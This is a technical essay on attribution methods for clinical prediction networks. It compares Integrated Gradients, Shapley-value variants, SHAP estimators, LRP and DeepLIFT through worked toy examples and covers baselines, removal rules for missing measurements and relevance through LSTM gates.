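With the unmeasured baseline, the decision to order the test gets three times as much credit as its result, while with the measured baseline the result gets all the credit. Setting the mask's baseline to the patient's own mask can make an attribution map look more medical, since all the credit then goes to physiological values, but it also hides any reliance on doctors' decisions. An analyst who suspects such reliance should set the mask's baseline to 0 for measured cells and 1 for unmeasured ones, because a mask entry equal to its baseline always gets zero attribution.

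### Points that no patient occupies

The path from m = 0 to m = 1 passes through m = 0.5, which would mean that a lactate test was half ordered. No training record contains such a value, but the gradient there counts as much as the gradient at the patient's actual values. Ordinary measurements have a milder form of the problem, because the straight line can pass through combinations of values that rarely or never occur together. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) observe in *Causal Integrated Gradients* that the line implicitly treats the inputs as independent.

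Michiels and colleagues' method makes the path follow a causal graph that the analyst supplies, so a cause also receives attribution for its effects. This violates sensitivity (b), because an input that the model never uses can receive a score for influencing one that it does use. They tested the method on simulated data and gene expression data. Using it in intensive care would require a graph of how drugs, organs and laboratory values affect one another. Other variants use a generative model to keep the intermediate points close to real data; *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several.

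For coded events, almost all of the path lies outside the data. Nothing lies halfway between a diabetes code and no code, so there is no gradient with respect to the code itself. The usual solution is to take the gradient with respect to the embedding, the learned vector that the network looks up for each code. The path runs from a baseline vector, often all zeros, to the code's vector. A vocabulary of 5,000 codes occupies only 5,000 points in this space, and the path will almost never touch any of them before its endpoint.

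Each entry of the vector gets its own score, and the analyst adds these to score the event. If a code's vector is (0.8, −0.5), the baseline is zero, and the average slopes along the path are 1.0 and 0.6, the entries score 0.8 and −0.3, and the code scores 0.5. Completeness still holds, because the proof requires the model to have gradients along the path but doesn't require the points between the baseline and the vector to represent real codes.

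Sundararajan and colleagues concede that an all-zeros embedding is not a valid input to a text network. They defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is the limit of unimportance. This may not carry over to medical codes. A rare diagnosis gets few updates during training, so the length of its vector may mostly reflect its random initialization.

Two further choices about the baseline are easy to overlook. The first is whether it keeps information about timing. In a model such as that of Zheng and colleagues, the date of the event and the patient's age modify each vector. If the baseline keeps this information, the score concerns the type of event; otherwise, it also covers the timing. The second choice is the baseline's length, which normally matches that of the patient's sequence. Someone with 300 codes is then compared with a record of 300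 blank events, which is different from a person with no medical history. In the baseline for their translation network, Sundararajan and colleagues zeroed every embedding except the markers for the start and end of the sentence.

### Averaging over baselines

Instead of defending one baseline, an analyst can use many. Expected gradients, introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), draws baselines from the training data:

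EG_i = E[ (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) ]

The average E runs over random training patients x′ and random fractions α between 0 and 1. In practice, the computer repeatedly draws one patient and one fraction, evaluates the expression in brackets, and averages the results. Michiels and colleagues note that drawing both at once gives an unbiased estimate, so the computer doesn't have to compute a full integral for each baseline.

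When scores are averaged over baselines taken from real records, they add up to F(x) minus the average prediction for those baselines. This total is easier to explain than a comparison with a patient whose every value is average, because the prediction for that patient may differ from the average prediction. Real records also have whole-number masks and values that occurred together, although the points between each baseline and the patient are still artificial.

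Even with averaging, the analyst must choose which baselines to average. If half the baselines in the toy model are (0, 0) and half are (0, 3), the average scores are 12 for a and 6 for b, the reverse of the result for (0, 0) alone. In a hospital, the analyst could draw baselines from all patients, from survivors, or from patients of the same age, and each group gives a different comparison. Average values can also still score zero. In a linear model, expected gradients gives exactly the same scores as a single baseline at the mean, so an average lactate scores zero under both methods.

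Software libraries usually offer this estimator under the name GradientSHAP. Some versions also add random noise to the patient's values before each draw, and the scores then explain the average prediction over the noisy copies. Despite its name, the method doesn't in general compute Shapley values. In the toy example, with (0, 0) as the only baseline and no noise, it gives a and b scores of 6 and 12, but their Shapley values must be equal.

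### How many steps are enough?

For a single baseline, the computer replaces the integral with an average over m equally spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues place them at the fractions 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. With m = 1 the only point is the patient, and for a zero baseline the method reduces to gradient times input. More steps bring the toy scores closer to 6 and 12:

| Steps | Score of a | Score of b | Total | Completeness gap |
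|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 36 | 54 | 36 |
| 10 | 6.93 | 13.86 | 20.79 | 2.79 |
| 50 | 6.18 | 12.36 | 18.54 | 0.54 |
| 300 | 6.03 | 12.06 | 18.09 | 0.09 |

The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the scores and F(x) − F(x′). Both are easy to compute, so the gap can be used to check every explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues advise adding steps until it is small. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the approximation within 5%, but a translation LSTM needed 100 to 1,000 because it was so nonlinear. Clinical LSTMs may need similar numbers, and each step requires another gradient computation. Placing the points in the middle of each interval also reduces the gap. With ten steps placed this way, the toy model's scores total 17.96.

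A percentage limit on the gap works poorly for a patient whose risk is close to the baseline risk, because even a tiny error is then a large percentage of the difference to be explained. An absolute limit, such as 0.01 on the logit scale, avoids this. The gap can also be small when the scores are wrong, since errors in different inputs may cancel. For a² − b² at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, a single step gives scores of 2 and −2 instead of the exact 1 and −1, but they still add up to the correct total of 0. Doubling the number of steps once to check that the individual scores stay about the same is therefore worthwhile.

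## What do Shapley values guarantee, and what does it mean to remove a measurement?

Integrated Gradients moves all inputs together from the baseline to the patient's values. The Shapley method reveals the inputs one at a time, each in a single step, and averages each input's effect on the prediction over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In a risk model, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the change in the prediction.

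### The formula

Let v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are known, and let M be the number of inputs. The Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The second bracket is the change in the output when i becomes known after the inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. For example, lactate, blood pressure and age can be arranged in six orders. Lactate comes first in two of them, last in two, and second in two, once after blood pressure and once after age.

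The toy model f(a, b) = a·b² at (2, 3) has only two orders. With a baseline of (0, 0), the output stays at 0 until both inputs are known:

| Order | Change from a | Change from b |
|---|---|---|
| a first, then b | 0 | 18 |
| b first, then a | 18 | 0 |
| Average | 9 | 9 |

Integrated Gradients gives 6 to a and 12 to b for the same prediction and baseline. With a baseline of (1, 1), revealing a raises the output from 1 to 2 if a comes first and from 9 to 18 if it comes second. The Shapley value of a is the average of these two increases, which is 5, and b gets the remaining 12 of the 17-point total.

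### Why the division is unique

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the total satisfies efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity. The toy model with baseline (1, 1) shows why. Its output starts at 1. Knowing a adds 1, knowing b adds 8, and knowing both adds a further 8. Efficiency and the dummy axiom assign the 1 from knowing a to a, and the 8 from knowing b to b. The further 8 depends on a and b equally, so symmetry gives each of them 4. By additivity, the totals are 5 for a and 12 for b. Every function v can be split into parts like these, some possibly negative, so the axioms determine the division for every v.

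The Shapley result depends heavily on additivity. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites a game theory textbook that calls this axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without additivity, we could divide the 17 points equally among all inputs that have any effect, and a and b would get 8.5 each.

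Lundberg and Lee (2017) restated the theorem for machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP. They derived the formula from local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and claimed that symmetry was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) give a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. It is a method that always reveals the inputs in the same order. For x₁·x₂·x₃ with every input at 1 and a zero baseline, it assigns the whole output to the last input. The method satisfies all three properties but not symmetry, so symmetry has to be assumed.

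Lundberg and Lee also asked people to explain a made-up "sickness score", which is 5 for fever or cough alone, 2 for both and 0 for neither. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley values are 1 and 1. The most common answers agreed better with Shapley values than with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction. This suggests that Shapley values are plausible to people for a rule with two inputs, but it has little bearing on a network that reads thousands of cells.

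### Jumps and diagonals

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are both complete, linear and symmetric, yet they disagree about the toy model. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the difference by cutting each input into m equal steps and treating every step as a separate player. Applying the Shapley formula to these players and adding up the scores for each input gives:

| Steps per input | Score of a | Score of b |
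|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 6.03 | 11.97 |

As the steps shrink, the scores approach 6 and 12. On a graph of a against b, the Shapley value averages over routes along the edges of the rectangle between baseline and patient, while Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal. Game theorists call the diagonal result the Aumann–Shapley value.

The table also contradicts Ancona and colleagues' claim that Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy completeness, sensitivity (b), symmetry, linearity and continuity. The method with two steps per input satisfies all five and gives 7.5 and 10.5. The claim holds for inputs that are either on or off, but measurements can take values in between.

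Sundararajan and Najmi therefore add axioms to separate the two methods. The decisive axiom for Shapley values with a baseline is demand monotonicity, which requires that raising an input never lower its score if the output never falls as that input rises. Integrated Gradients violates this for min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline. When x₂ = 1, raising x₁ from 0.5 to 1.5 raises the output from 0.5 to 1 but lowers the score of x₁ from 0.5 to 0, because x₂ is now the smaller input. The Shapley value of x₁ rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

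Proportionality is a reason to prefer Integrated Gradients instead. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs, whereas the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Switching an input straight from its baseline to its real value, as Shapley values do, suits a mask or a diagnosis code, which has no halfway state. For measurements, the choice between the two methods is less clear, because switching them one at a time creates patients with some real values and some baseline ones.

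### One theorem, many games

The theorem settles how to divide the output once v is fixed, but it does not determine v. Somebody has to decide what the network receives in place of an unknown input. Lundberg and Lee state their result only "for a given simplified input mapping", a condition that citations of the theorem can easily drop. Three value functions are common:

| Version | v(S) | Source of the unknown inputs |
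|---|---|---|
| Single-baseline | F(x_S, x′_rest) | the baseline |
| Interventional, or marginal | average of F(x_S, X_rest) | randomly drawn patients |
| Conditional, or observational | average of F(X), given X_S = x_S | patients who share the known values |

The interventional scores are the average of the single-baseline scores computed with each random patient as the baseline. Sarpong and Commey note that the interventional and conditional scores agree in general only if the inputs are independent, which clinical measurements rarely are.

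For example, haemoglobin (the concentration of the protein that carries oxygen) and haematocrit (the share of blood volume that red cells take up) rise and fall together. Let H and K be their standardised values, and suppose their correlation is 0.9. Suppose also that a model's logit is −H, so the model does not use K. A patient with H = −2 and K = −2 has a logit 2 points above the average.

In the interventional version, haemoglobin scores 2 and haematocrit, which the model does not use, scores 0. In the conditional version, knowing only that K = −2 makes low haemoglobin likely, and if the relationship is linear, the expected logit is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Haematocrit therefore adds 1.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it scores the average, 0.9, which is nearly half the total. Haemoglobin gets the remaining 1.1.

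The interventional version has a different problem. To compute v when only haematocrit is known, it combines this patient's very low haematocrit with the haemoglobin of random patients, many of whom have normal blood, and nobody could have both values. This does no harm here because the model ignores haematocrit. But if H and K are always equal, another network that computes −4H + 3K agrees with −H on every real patient, so no amount of training data can distinguish the two. Its interventional scores are 8 for haemoglobin and −6 for haematocrit. These scores describe the function correctly, but they depend on its outputs for patients who could not exist. The conditional scores are 1 for each measurement in both networks.

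### The case for each version

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a causal argument for the interventional version. They distinguish a property of the patient from the number entered into the algorithm. In the body, changing haemoglobin would also change haematocrit, but a programmer can change one entry without changing the other. They argue that an explanation of the algorithm concerns the effects of its entries, so unknown entries should come from their ordinary distribution, without conditioning on the known ones.

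Their experiments provide less support than their argument does. For linear models, they compared both versions with a "true" contribution, defined as the coefficient times the input's value minus its mean. The interventional version came closer, but this was guaranteed, because for a linear model that quantity is exactly the interventional Shapley value.

Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional version because it violates sensitivity (b). They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available variables, but the conditional version still gave credit to the other seven. They also found the conditional version very sensitive to sparse data. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact values, the first value revealed identifies the record. Whichever input comes first then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders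 gives every input the same score. Treating similar values as equal avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

Lundberg and Lee, by contrast, defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used the interventional version as an approximation that assumes independent inputs. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for the conditional version, warns that this approximation can mislead when inputs are highly dependent, because it relies on the model's output for implausible combinations, which has little practical relevance. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument by Aas and others that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. People also differ on which version they mean by the name SHAP. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*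 (2026) calls the conditional version standard, but KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose algorithm, computes the interventional one.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the interventional and conditional versions a catch-22. The interventional version depends on the model's behaviour outside the data. They cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real records but have KernelSHAP scores that look fair. The conditional version needs a second model to estimate how the inputs depend on one another, and errors in that model end up in the explanation. Adding a redundant copy of an input also changes the conditional scores.

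The toy model shows how large this last effect can be. Suppose a and b are independent and nearly always 0, like the doses of two rarely used drugs. The conditional scores are then close to the zero-baseline scores of 9 and 9. If the record also contains an exact copy of b, either copy reveals the other. At least one copy comes before a in two-thirds of the orders, so a scores 12 and each copy of b scores 3. Forward-filling can produce many such copies. If b were a result that filled 72 cells, a would score about 17.75, and the 72 cells would share the remaining 0.25.

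Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on survey data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Body mass index gets credit only in the conditional version. That credit is useful to someone who suspects that a model has reconstructed an excluded variable from the others, but confusing to someone who wants to know which variables the model uses.

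Chen and colleagues also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene expression data from leukaemia patients. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores. However, the model was a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. When they switched to an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over the group, the interventional ranking also improved. A better choice of model can therefore provide some of the benefit of using conditional scores.

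Faithfulness concerns what the model used, so the interventional or single-baseline version of Shapley values suits it better. But when many entries in a hospital data grid are near-copies of each other, using either version means accepting scores based partly on combinations of values that no real patient could have.

### What it means to remove a measurement

In clinical records, not knowing a lactate level is different from knowing that nobody measured it. Lundberg and Lee averaged over unknown inputs because most models cannot accept missing values. Many clinical networks can, because they are trained on incomplete records with a mask. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which classifies explanation methods by how they remove inputs, lists missingness during training as a separate approach. Missingness is informative in hospital data, so the network may treat an unmeasured lactate as a sign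 of lower risk, even though this approach seems ideal for such data.

Take a variant of the earlier lactate model, in which m is again the mask and v is now the number in the cell, whether measured or filled in:

logit = −3 + m + 0.5·v

The patient has a new result two standard deviations above average, so m = 1, v = 2 and the logit is −1. The previous result was 1.6. To keep the example simple, suppose the median is 0, the same as the average. There are at least four ways to remove the new result:

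| Removal rule | m | v | Logit | Credit for the new result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the event and fill the gap with the median | 0 | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| Delete the event and carry the last value forward | 0 | 1.6 | −2.2 | 1.2 |
| Insert the median and leave the mask at 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Carry the last value forward and leave the mask at 1 | 1 | 1.6 | −1.2 | 0.2 |

If lactate enters the model only through these terms, the last column is its Shapley value under each rule. Lactate's credit varies tenfold across the rules, even though the model, the patient and the formula are the same. Each rule defines a different game, and the theorem guarantees a unique division of credit within each game.

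The games also correspond to different clinical questions. Deleting the event and filling the gap with the median measures the effect of ordering the test and getting this result. Replacing the value with the median but leaving the mask unchanged measures the effect of this result compared with a typical one. Carrying the last value forward measures how much the new result changed the information the model already had, so a lactate that has been dangerously high all day gets almost no credit at its latest measurement. That score is right for explaining why the risk has just risen, but it would mislead a doctor who wants to know why the risk is high.

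Deletion also has to be consistent. If one result fills 72 cells and the analyst removes only one of them, the value disappears for five minutes and then returns. If the analyst removes the value but not the mask, the input still indicates that a measurement took place. The time since the previous measurement has to change too. It is safer to treat a result, its mask, its time interval and every cell that copies it as one player. In an event list the analyst can delete the entry, although a shorter list may itself suggest that doctors had less reason to test the patient.

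How realistic a record looks after a measurement is deleted depends on how consistently the ward takes that measurement. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* (Chen, Lundberg and colleagues, 2021) used fifteen bedside signals from two operating-room datasets and the intensive-care dataset MIMIC-III. The operating rooms measured all fifteen consistently, but only blood oxygen was measured consistently in MIMIC-III. Deleting blood pressure therefore creates a record unlike almost any in an operating-room model's training data, whereas an intensive-care model was probably trained on many similar records.

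### KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP

KernelSHAP turns the Shapley formula into a regression. It looks for scores whose sums match v(S) as closely as possible for all sets S, by minimising

Σ_S k(S) · [ v(S) − φ₀ − Σ_{i in S} φ_i ]²

with the weights

k(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ]

Here φ₀ is the output when nothing is known, and C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of the same size as S. With ten inputs, a set of one or nine inputs has a weight of 0.1, while a set of five has a weight of about 0.0014. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the regression has to match the model's output on both exactly.

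For the toy model with baseline (1, 1), the exact matches require φ₀ = 1 and φ_a + φ_b = 17. The other two sets have equal weights. Since v is 2 when only a is known and 9 when only b is known, the regression minimises (1 − φ_a)² + (8 − φ_b)² subject to that sum. The solution is φ_a = 5 and φ_b = 12, the same as the average over orders.

The number of sets doubles with every added input, so KernelSHAP uses a random sample of them. It fills the unknown inputs from background records, so its scores estimate the interventional version. Because the regression forces the scores to add up to the correct total, checking completeness can't show whether the sample was large enough. Repeating the calculation with a different random sample is a better check. Ancona and colleagues add that the lasso penalty, which reduces the number of model evaluations, biases the scores.

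DeepSHAP avoids sampling sets by working backward through the network. It computes Shapley values for small components, such as a single activation function, and combines them with a chain rule like the one for gradients. Shapley values do not generally obey a chain rule, as Ancona and colleagues point out. Sundararajan and Najmi show the resulting error for x₁·x₂·x₃ with every input at 1 and a zero baseline. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, but the true Shapley values are 1/3 each.

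The toy model has the same problem. Computing it as a·(b·b) assigns 9 to a and 9 to b. Computing it as (a·b)·b first assigns 9 to the product a·b and 9 to the second b, then splits the first 9 equally, so a gets 4.5 and b gets 13.5. Lundberg and Lee's list of components with easy solutions includes linear functions, max pooling and activation functions with one input, but not multiplication, so the gates of a GRU and the attention layers of a transformer need an additional rule.

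GradientSHAP, the estimator of expected gradients described earlier, can use the same background patients as KernelSHAP, but it estimates Aumann–Shapley values in place of Shapley values. On the toy model with baseline (0, 0), the three algorithms give:

| Method | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP with all sets | 9 | 9 |
| DeepSHAP, computed as a·(b·b) | 9 | 9 |
| DeepSHAP, computed as (a·b)·b | 4.5 | 13.5 |
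| GradientSHAP without noise | 6 | 12 |

The term "SHAP values" for a neural network could refer to any of these rows, so a paper that reports them needs to name the algorithm, the background data and the removal rule.

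## How is relevance passed back through a recurrent network?

DeepSHAP and the two best-known propagation methods, LRP and DeepLIFT, all need an extra rule wherever a network multiplies two activations, which a recurrent network does at every time step. This rule determines how much credit a measurement gets for changing how the network processes other measurements.

The attraction of both methods is speed. One forward pass computes the prediction and one backward pass computes every score, even for a record with hundreds of thousands of cells. (DeepLIFT also needs a forward pass for its baseline.)

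### The epsilon rule

LRP starts from the output score, usually the logit, and treats it as the relevance of the output neuron. It then divides this relevance among the neurons one layer down, and repeats the division until it reaches the inputs. Suppose neuron j multiplies each activation a_i by a weight w_ij and adds a bias to get the sum z_j. If its relevance is R_j, the epsilon rule passes this much to neuron i:

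R_{i←j} = R_j · a_i·w_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j))

A neuron that feeds several others sums the relevance it receives from each. Activation functions such as ReLU and tanh pass relevance back unchanged. The stabiliser ε, a small positive number, keeps the denominator away from zero.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1, a bias of 0.5 and two inputs: a standardised lactate of 2 with weight 1.5, and a standardised blood pressure of 1.5 with weight −1. Then z_j = (2 × 1.5) + (1.5 × −1) + 0.5 = 2.

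| | Contribution to z_j | Relevance with ε = 0 | Relevance with ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Blood pressure | −1.5 | −0.75 | −0.6 |
| Bias | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |

Some relevance is lost to the bias and the stabiliser. The bias has no inputs, so its share is not passed back any further, and the stabiliser absorbs another 0.2 in the last column. In practice ε is much smaller, often 0.001, so the stabiliser absorbs little unless positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Without a bias or stabiliser, contributions of 3 and −2.99 would give the two inputs 300 and −299 times the neuron's relevance.

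Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, also tried a version that divides the bias equally among the inputs. In the example with ε = 0, lactate would get 1.625 and blood pressure −0.625, which add up to 1. When they deleted words in order of relevance, this version did almost as well as the one that leaves relevance in the biases, so strict conservation did not improve faithfulness on that test.

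### DeepLIFT's differences

DeepLIFT divides the difference between the network's output on an input and its output on a baseline, called the reference, among the input features. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network on both the input and the reference and record how much each neuron's activation differs. Biases are the same in both runs, so they cancel and receive no relevance.

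A multiplier then plays the part of a slope. For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. For an activation function that turns x into y, the Rescale rule sets it to

m = Δy / Δx

where Δ is the difference from the reference. (When Δx is close to zero, the gradient takes its place.) DeepLIFT multiplies these numbers along each route from input to output, adds up the routes, and multiplies the result by the input's own difference.

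In a network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are two warning signs coded 0 or 1, either sign is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. If a patient has both, the gradient is zero and removing one sign changes nothing, so both methods give each sign a score of 0. The Rescale rule compares this patient with a baseline in which neither sign is present. Between the two, the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 0.5 and each sign scores 0.5.

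The ratio Δy/Δx is also the average slope of the activation function between the reference and the actual value, so *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes the Rescale rule as Integrated Gradients applied one layer at a time. The rule can also assign credit the way Integrated Gradients does. For example, if a network computes min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller input.

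Shrikumar and colleagues consider that misleading, because both inputs matter. Their alternative, RevealCancel, separates positive from negative contributions. *ISeeU* (2019), which used DeepLIFT to explain predicted deaths in intensive care, describes RevealCancel as computing the Shapley values of these two groups at each activation function. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), RevealCancel gives each input a score of 0.5. Like Rescale, it covers functions of a single input, so neither rule applies to a product.

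### Same function, different scores

The section on axioms gave LRP and DeepLIFT scores for two networks that compute the same function, F = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and G = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). The table adds the version of LRP that divides the bias, again at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1:

| Rule | F: x₁, x₂ | G: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, bias keeps its share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| LRP, bias divided equally among inputs | 2.5, −1.5 | 2, −1 |
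| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

The difference comes from where each network applies the threshold. In both, the first unit of x₁ has no effect on the output, but F subtracts that unit after combining x₁ and x₂, while G subtracts it from x₁ alone. A layer-by-layer rule therefore attributes the subtraction to both inputs in F but only to x₁ in G.

Sundararajan and colleagues explain that ordinary gradients obey the chain rule, so the result does not depend on the route through the network. They say the "discrete gradients" of DeepLIFT and LRP do not obey it. The inequality they print for this claim is an equality, because the middle term cancels. With one input, DeepLIFT must assign it the whole difference in the output. The failure can occur only when at least two inputs meet in a nonlinear neuron.

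They also report different LRP scores for the two networks, but the table shows that this difference depends on the bias. The agreement in the first row follows from an equivalence noted in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019). The epsilon rule without a stabiliser equals gradient times input if the network's only nonlinear parts are ReLUs and max pooling. In such networks, the rule is therefore implementation invariant, but it also has the failures of gradient times input. The equivalence does not hold for an LSTM, which contains sigmoids, tanh functions and products.

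A defender of propagation can reply that an explanation of a network should depend on how the network computes. F and G have different parts, and an engineer who wants to prune a neuron or retrain one layer needs to know which parts carry the signal. An invariant method would discard that information.

The reply is weaker when the scores go to a doctor. F and G give the same prediction for every possible patient, so no change to the record could reveal why x₁ should score 1.5 in one and 2 in the other. The usual evidence for LRP, which comes from deleting inputs and observing the output, can't justify the difference either, because deletion has identical effects on F and G. I would accept implementation dependence in exchange for a fast method, but the argument from internal computation doesn't make it desirable for input scores.

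### One step of an LSTM

An LSTM computes a candidate g_t from the current measurements x_t and the previous hidden state h_{t−1}, then updates its memory c_t and its hidden state h_t:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The forget gate f_t, input gate i_t and output gate o_t control erasing from, writing to and reading from the memory, respectively. Each is a sigmoid of its own weighted sum of x_t and h_{t−1}.

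Suppose one memory entry c is 1.0, the forget gate f is 0.9, the candidate g is 0.6 and the input gate i is 0.5. The new memory is f·c + i·g = 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. If its relevance is 2.4, the epsilon rule assigns 1.8 to f·c and 0.6 to i·g. The rule cannot divide these amounts further, because it applies to sums and each term is a product of a gate and a signal.

Arras, Montavon and colleagues proposed giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. The old memory then receives 1.8 and the candidate 0.6. The candidate is tanh of a weighted sum, so the epsilon rule can divide its 0.6 between the current measurements and the previous hidden state. The same procedure then repeats at step t − 1.

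The justification for giving the gate no relevance score is that it has already scaled the signal in the forward pass, and so controls the size of the signal's score. With an input gate of 0.1, a candidate value of 0.6 would add only 0.06 to the memory and would receive a much smaller share of the relevance than with a larger gate.

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, add a mathematical argument. They model the relevance of the product as a constant times sigmoid(z_g)·tanh(z_s), where z_g and z_s are the weighted sums behind the gate and the signal. They then look for the nearest point where this expression is zero and credit each part for its distance from there. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the expression vanishes only at z_s = 0. The nearest such point leaves z_g where it is, and the gate gets nothing. (The argument is exact only if the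 signal has no tanh, because tanh levels off.)

This amounts to choosing a baseline in which the signal is zero and the gate keeps its actual value. On the toy model a·b² at (2, 3), with b² as the gate, a receives all 18 and b receives 0, the same scores Integrated Gradients gave for the baseline (0, 3). If a were the gate, b would receive all 18. A real gate couldn't reach 9, but the example shows how much the scores depend on which factor the designer labelled a gate.

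### What acts only through a gate

A variable that influences the prediction only by opening or closing gates receives zero relevance under this rule. This could happen in intensive care with the GRU formula from the first section. Suppose the old state is −1, meaning low risk, and the candidate is 0.2 and depends only on lactate. Blood pressure affects only the update gate. While blood pressure is stable, the gate is 0.1 and the new state is −0.88. When blood pressure falls, the gate rises to 0.9 and the new state is 0.08. The fall in blood pressure accounts for the entire 0.96 increase in the new state, but LRP assigns 0.18 to the candidate, −0.1 to the old state and nothing to the current blood pressure.

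Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues produced this failure in a trained network. They trained an LSTM without forget and output gates to predict the final reward in a simulated game from the sequence of events. In the game, a player moves left or right and collects coins, which count only after the player picks up a moneybag. Picking up the moneybag opened the input gate of a coin counter in the network. The signal-takes-all rule gave relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag.

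Two other rules did detect it. One divides relevance between gate and signal in proportion to their values, and the other gives half to each. On the toy model, the proportional rule assigns 14.7 to b² and 3.3 to a, while the equal rule assigns 9 to each. In the moneybag experiment, both rules left a small part of the relevance stuck inside the LSTM. They also performed badly on ordinary LSTMs.

### Tests from 2017 to 2019

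The main comparisons of these rules used small networks that read text or numbers. These comparisons are now mostly of historical interest, and none used patient records.

The 2017 study tested LRP on a bidirectional LSTM that sorted film reviews into five sentiment classes with 46.3% accuracy. The test involved deleting up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences. For correctly classified sentences, deleting the words with the highest LRP relevance reduced accuracy faster than deleting words chosen by squared gradients or at random. But squared gradients are a weak baseline, since they can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

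Arras, Osman and colleagues compared more methods and added a task with a known answer. They trained 50 LSTMs with a single memory cell to add two marked numbers in a sequence, and another 50 to subtract the second from the first. A faithful score should rise with each number the network adds and fall with the number it subtracts, so the correlations between the scores and the two numbers should be 1 and 1 for addition, and 1 and −1 for subtraction. The last column shows the effect of deleting up to three words from correctly classified reviews, scaled so that random deletion is 0 and deletion guided by occlusion is 100. Occlusion replaces one input at a time with zero and measures the change in the class probability.

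| Method | Addition | Subtraction | Word deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal takes all | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, −0.99 | 97 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.01, 0.10 | 0.03, −0.08 | 15 |
| LRP, equal halves | 0.29, 0.51 | 0.08, −0.29 | −3 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, −0.99 | 66 |
| Occlusion of the raw score | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, −0.69 | 96 |

Occlusion failed on the subtraction task even though it measures the model's actual output. Arras, Osman and colleagues suggest that this happened because the network had always received two numbers in training, so its output was unreliable when it received only one. Deleting a blood test that every patient has could cause the same problem.

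The signal-takes-all rule clearly did best among the LRP rules, but the arithmetic task suited it. The usual version of the adding problem marks the relevant numbers with a separate input, which the researchers removed because nobody knows what score a marker should get. A marker would probably work through the gates, where this rule is weakest, and the mask for missing values in a clinical grid is the same kind of input. Clinical LSTMs also have many memory cells, and *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* reports that the rule did worse on the arithmetic task with more cells, possibly because the gates then stored some of the numbers.

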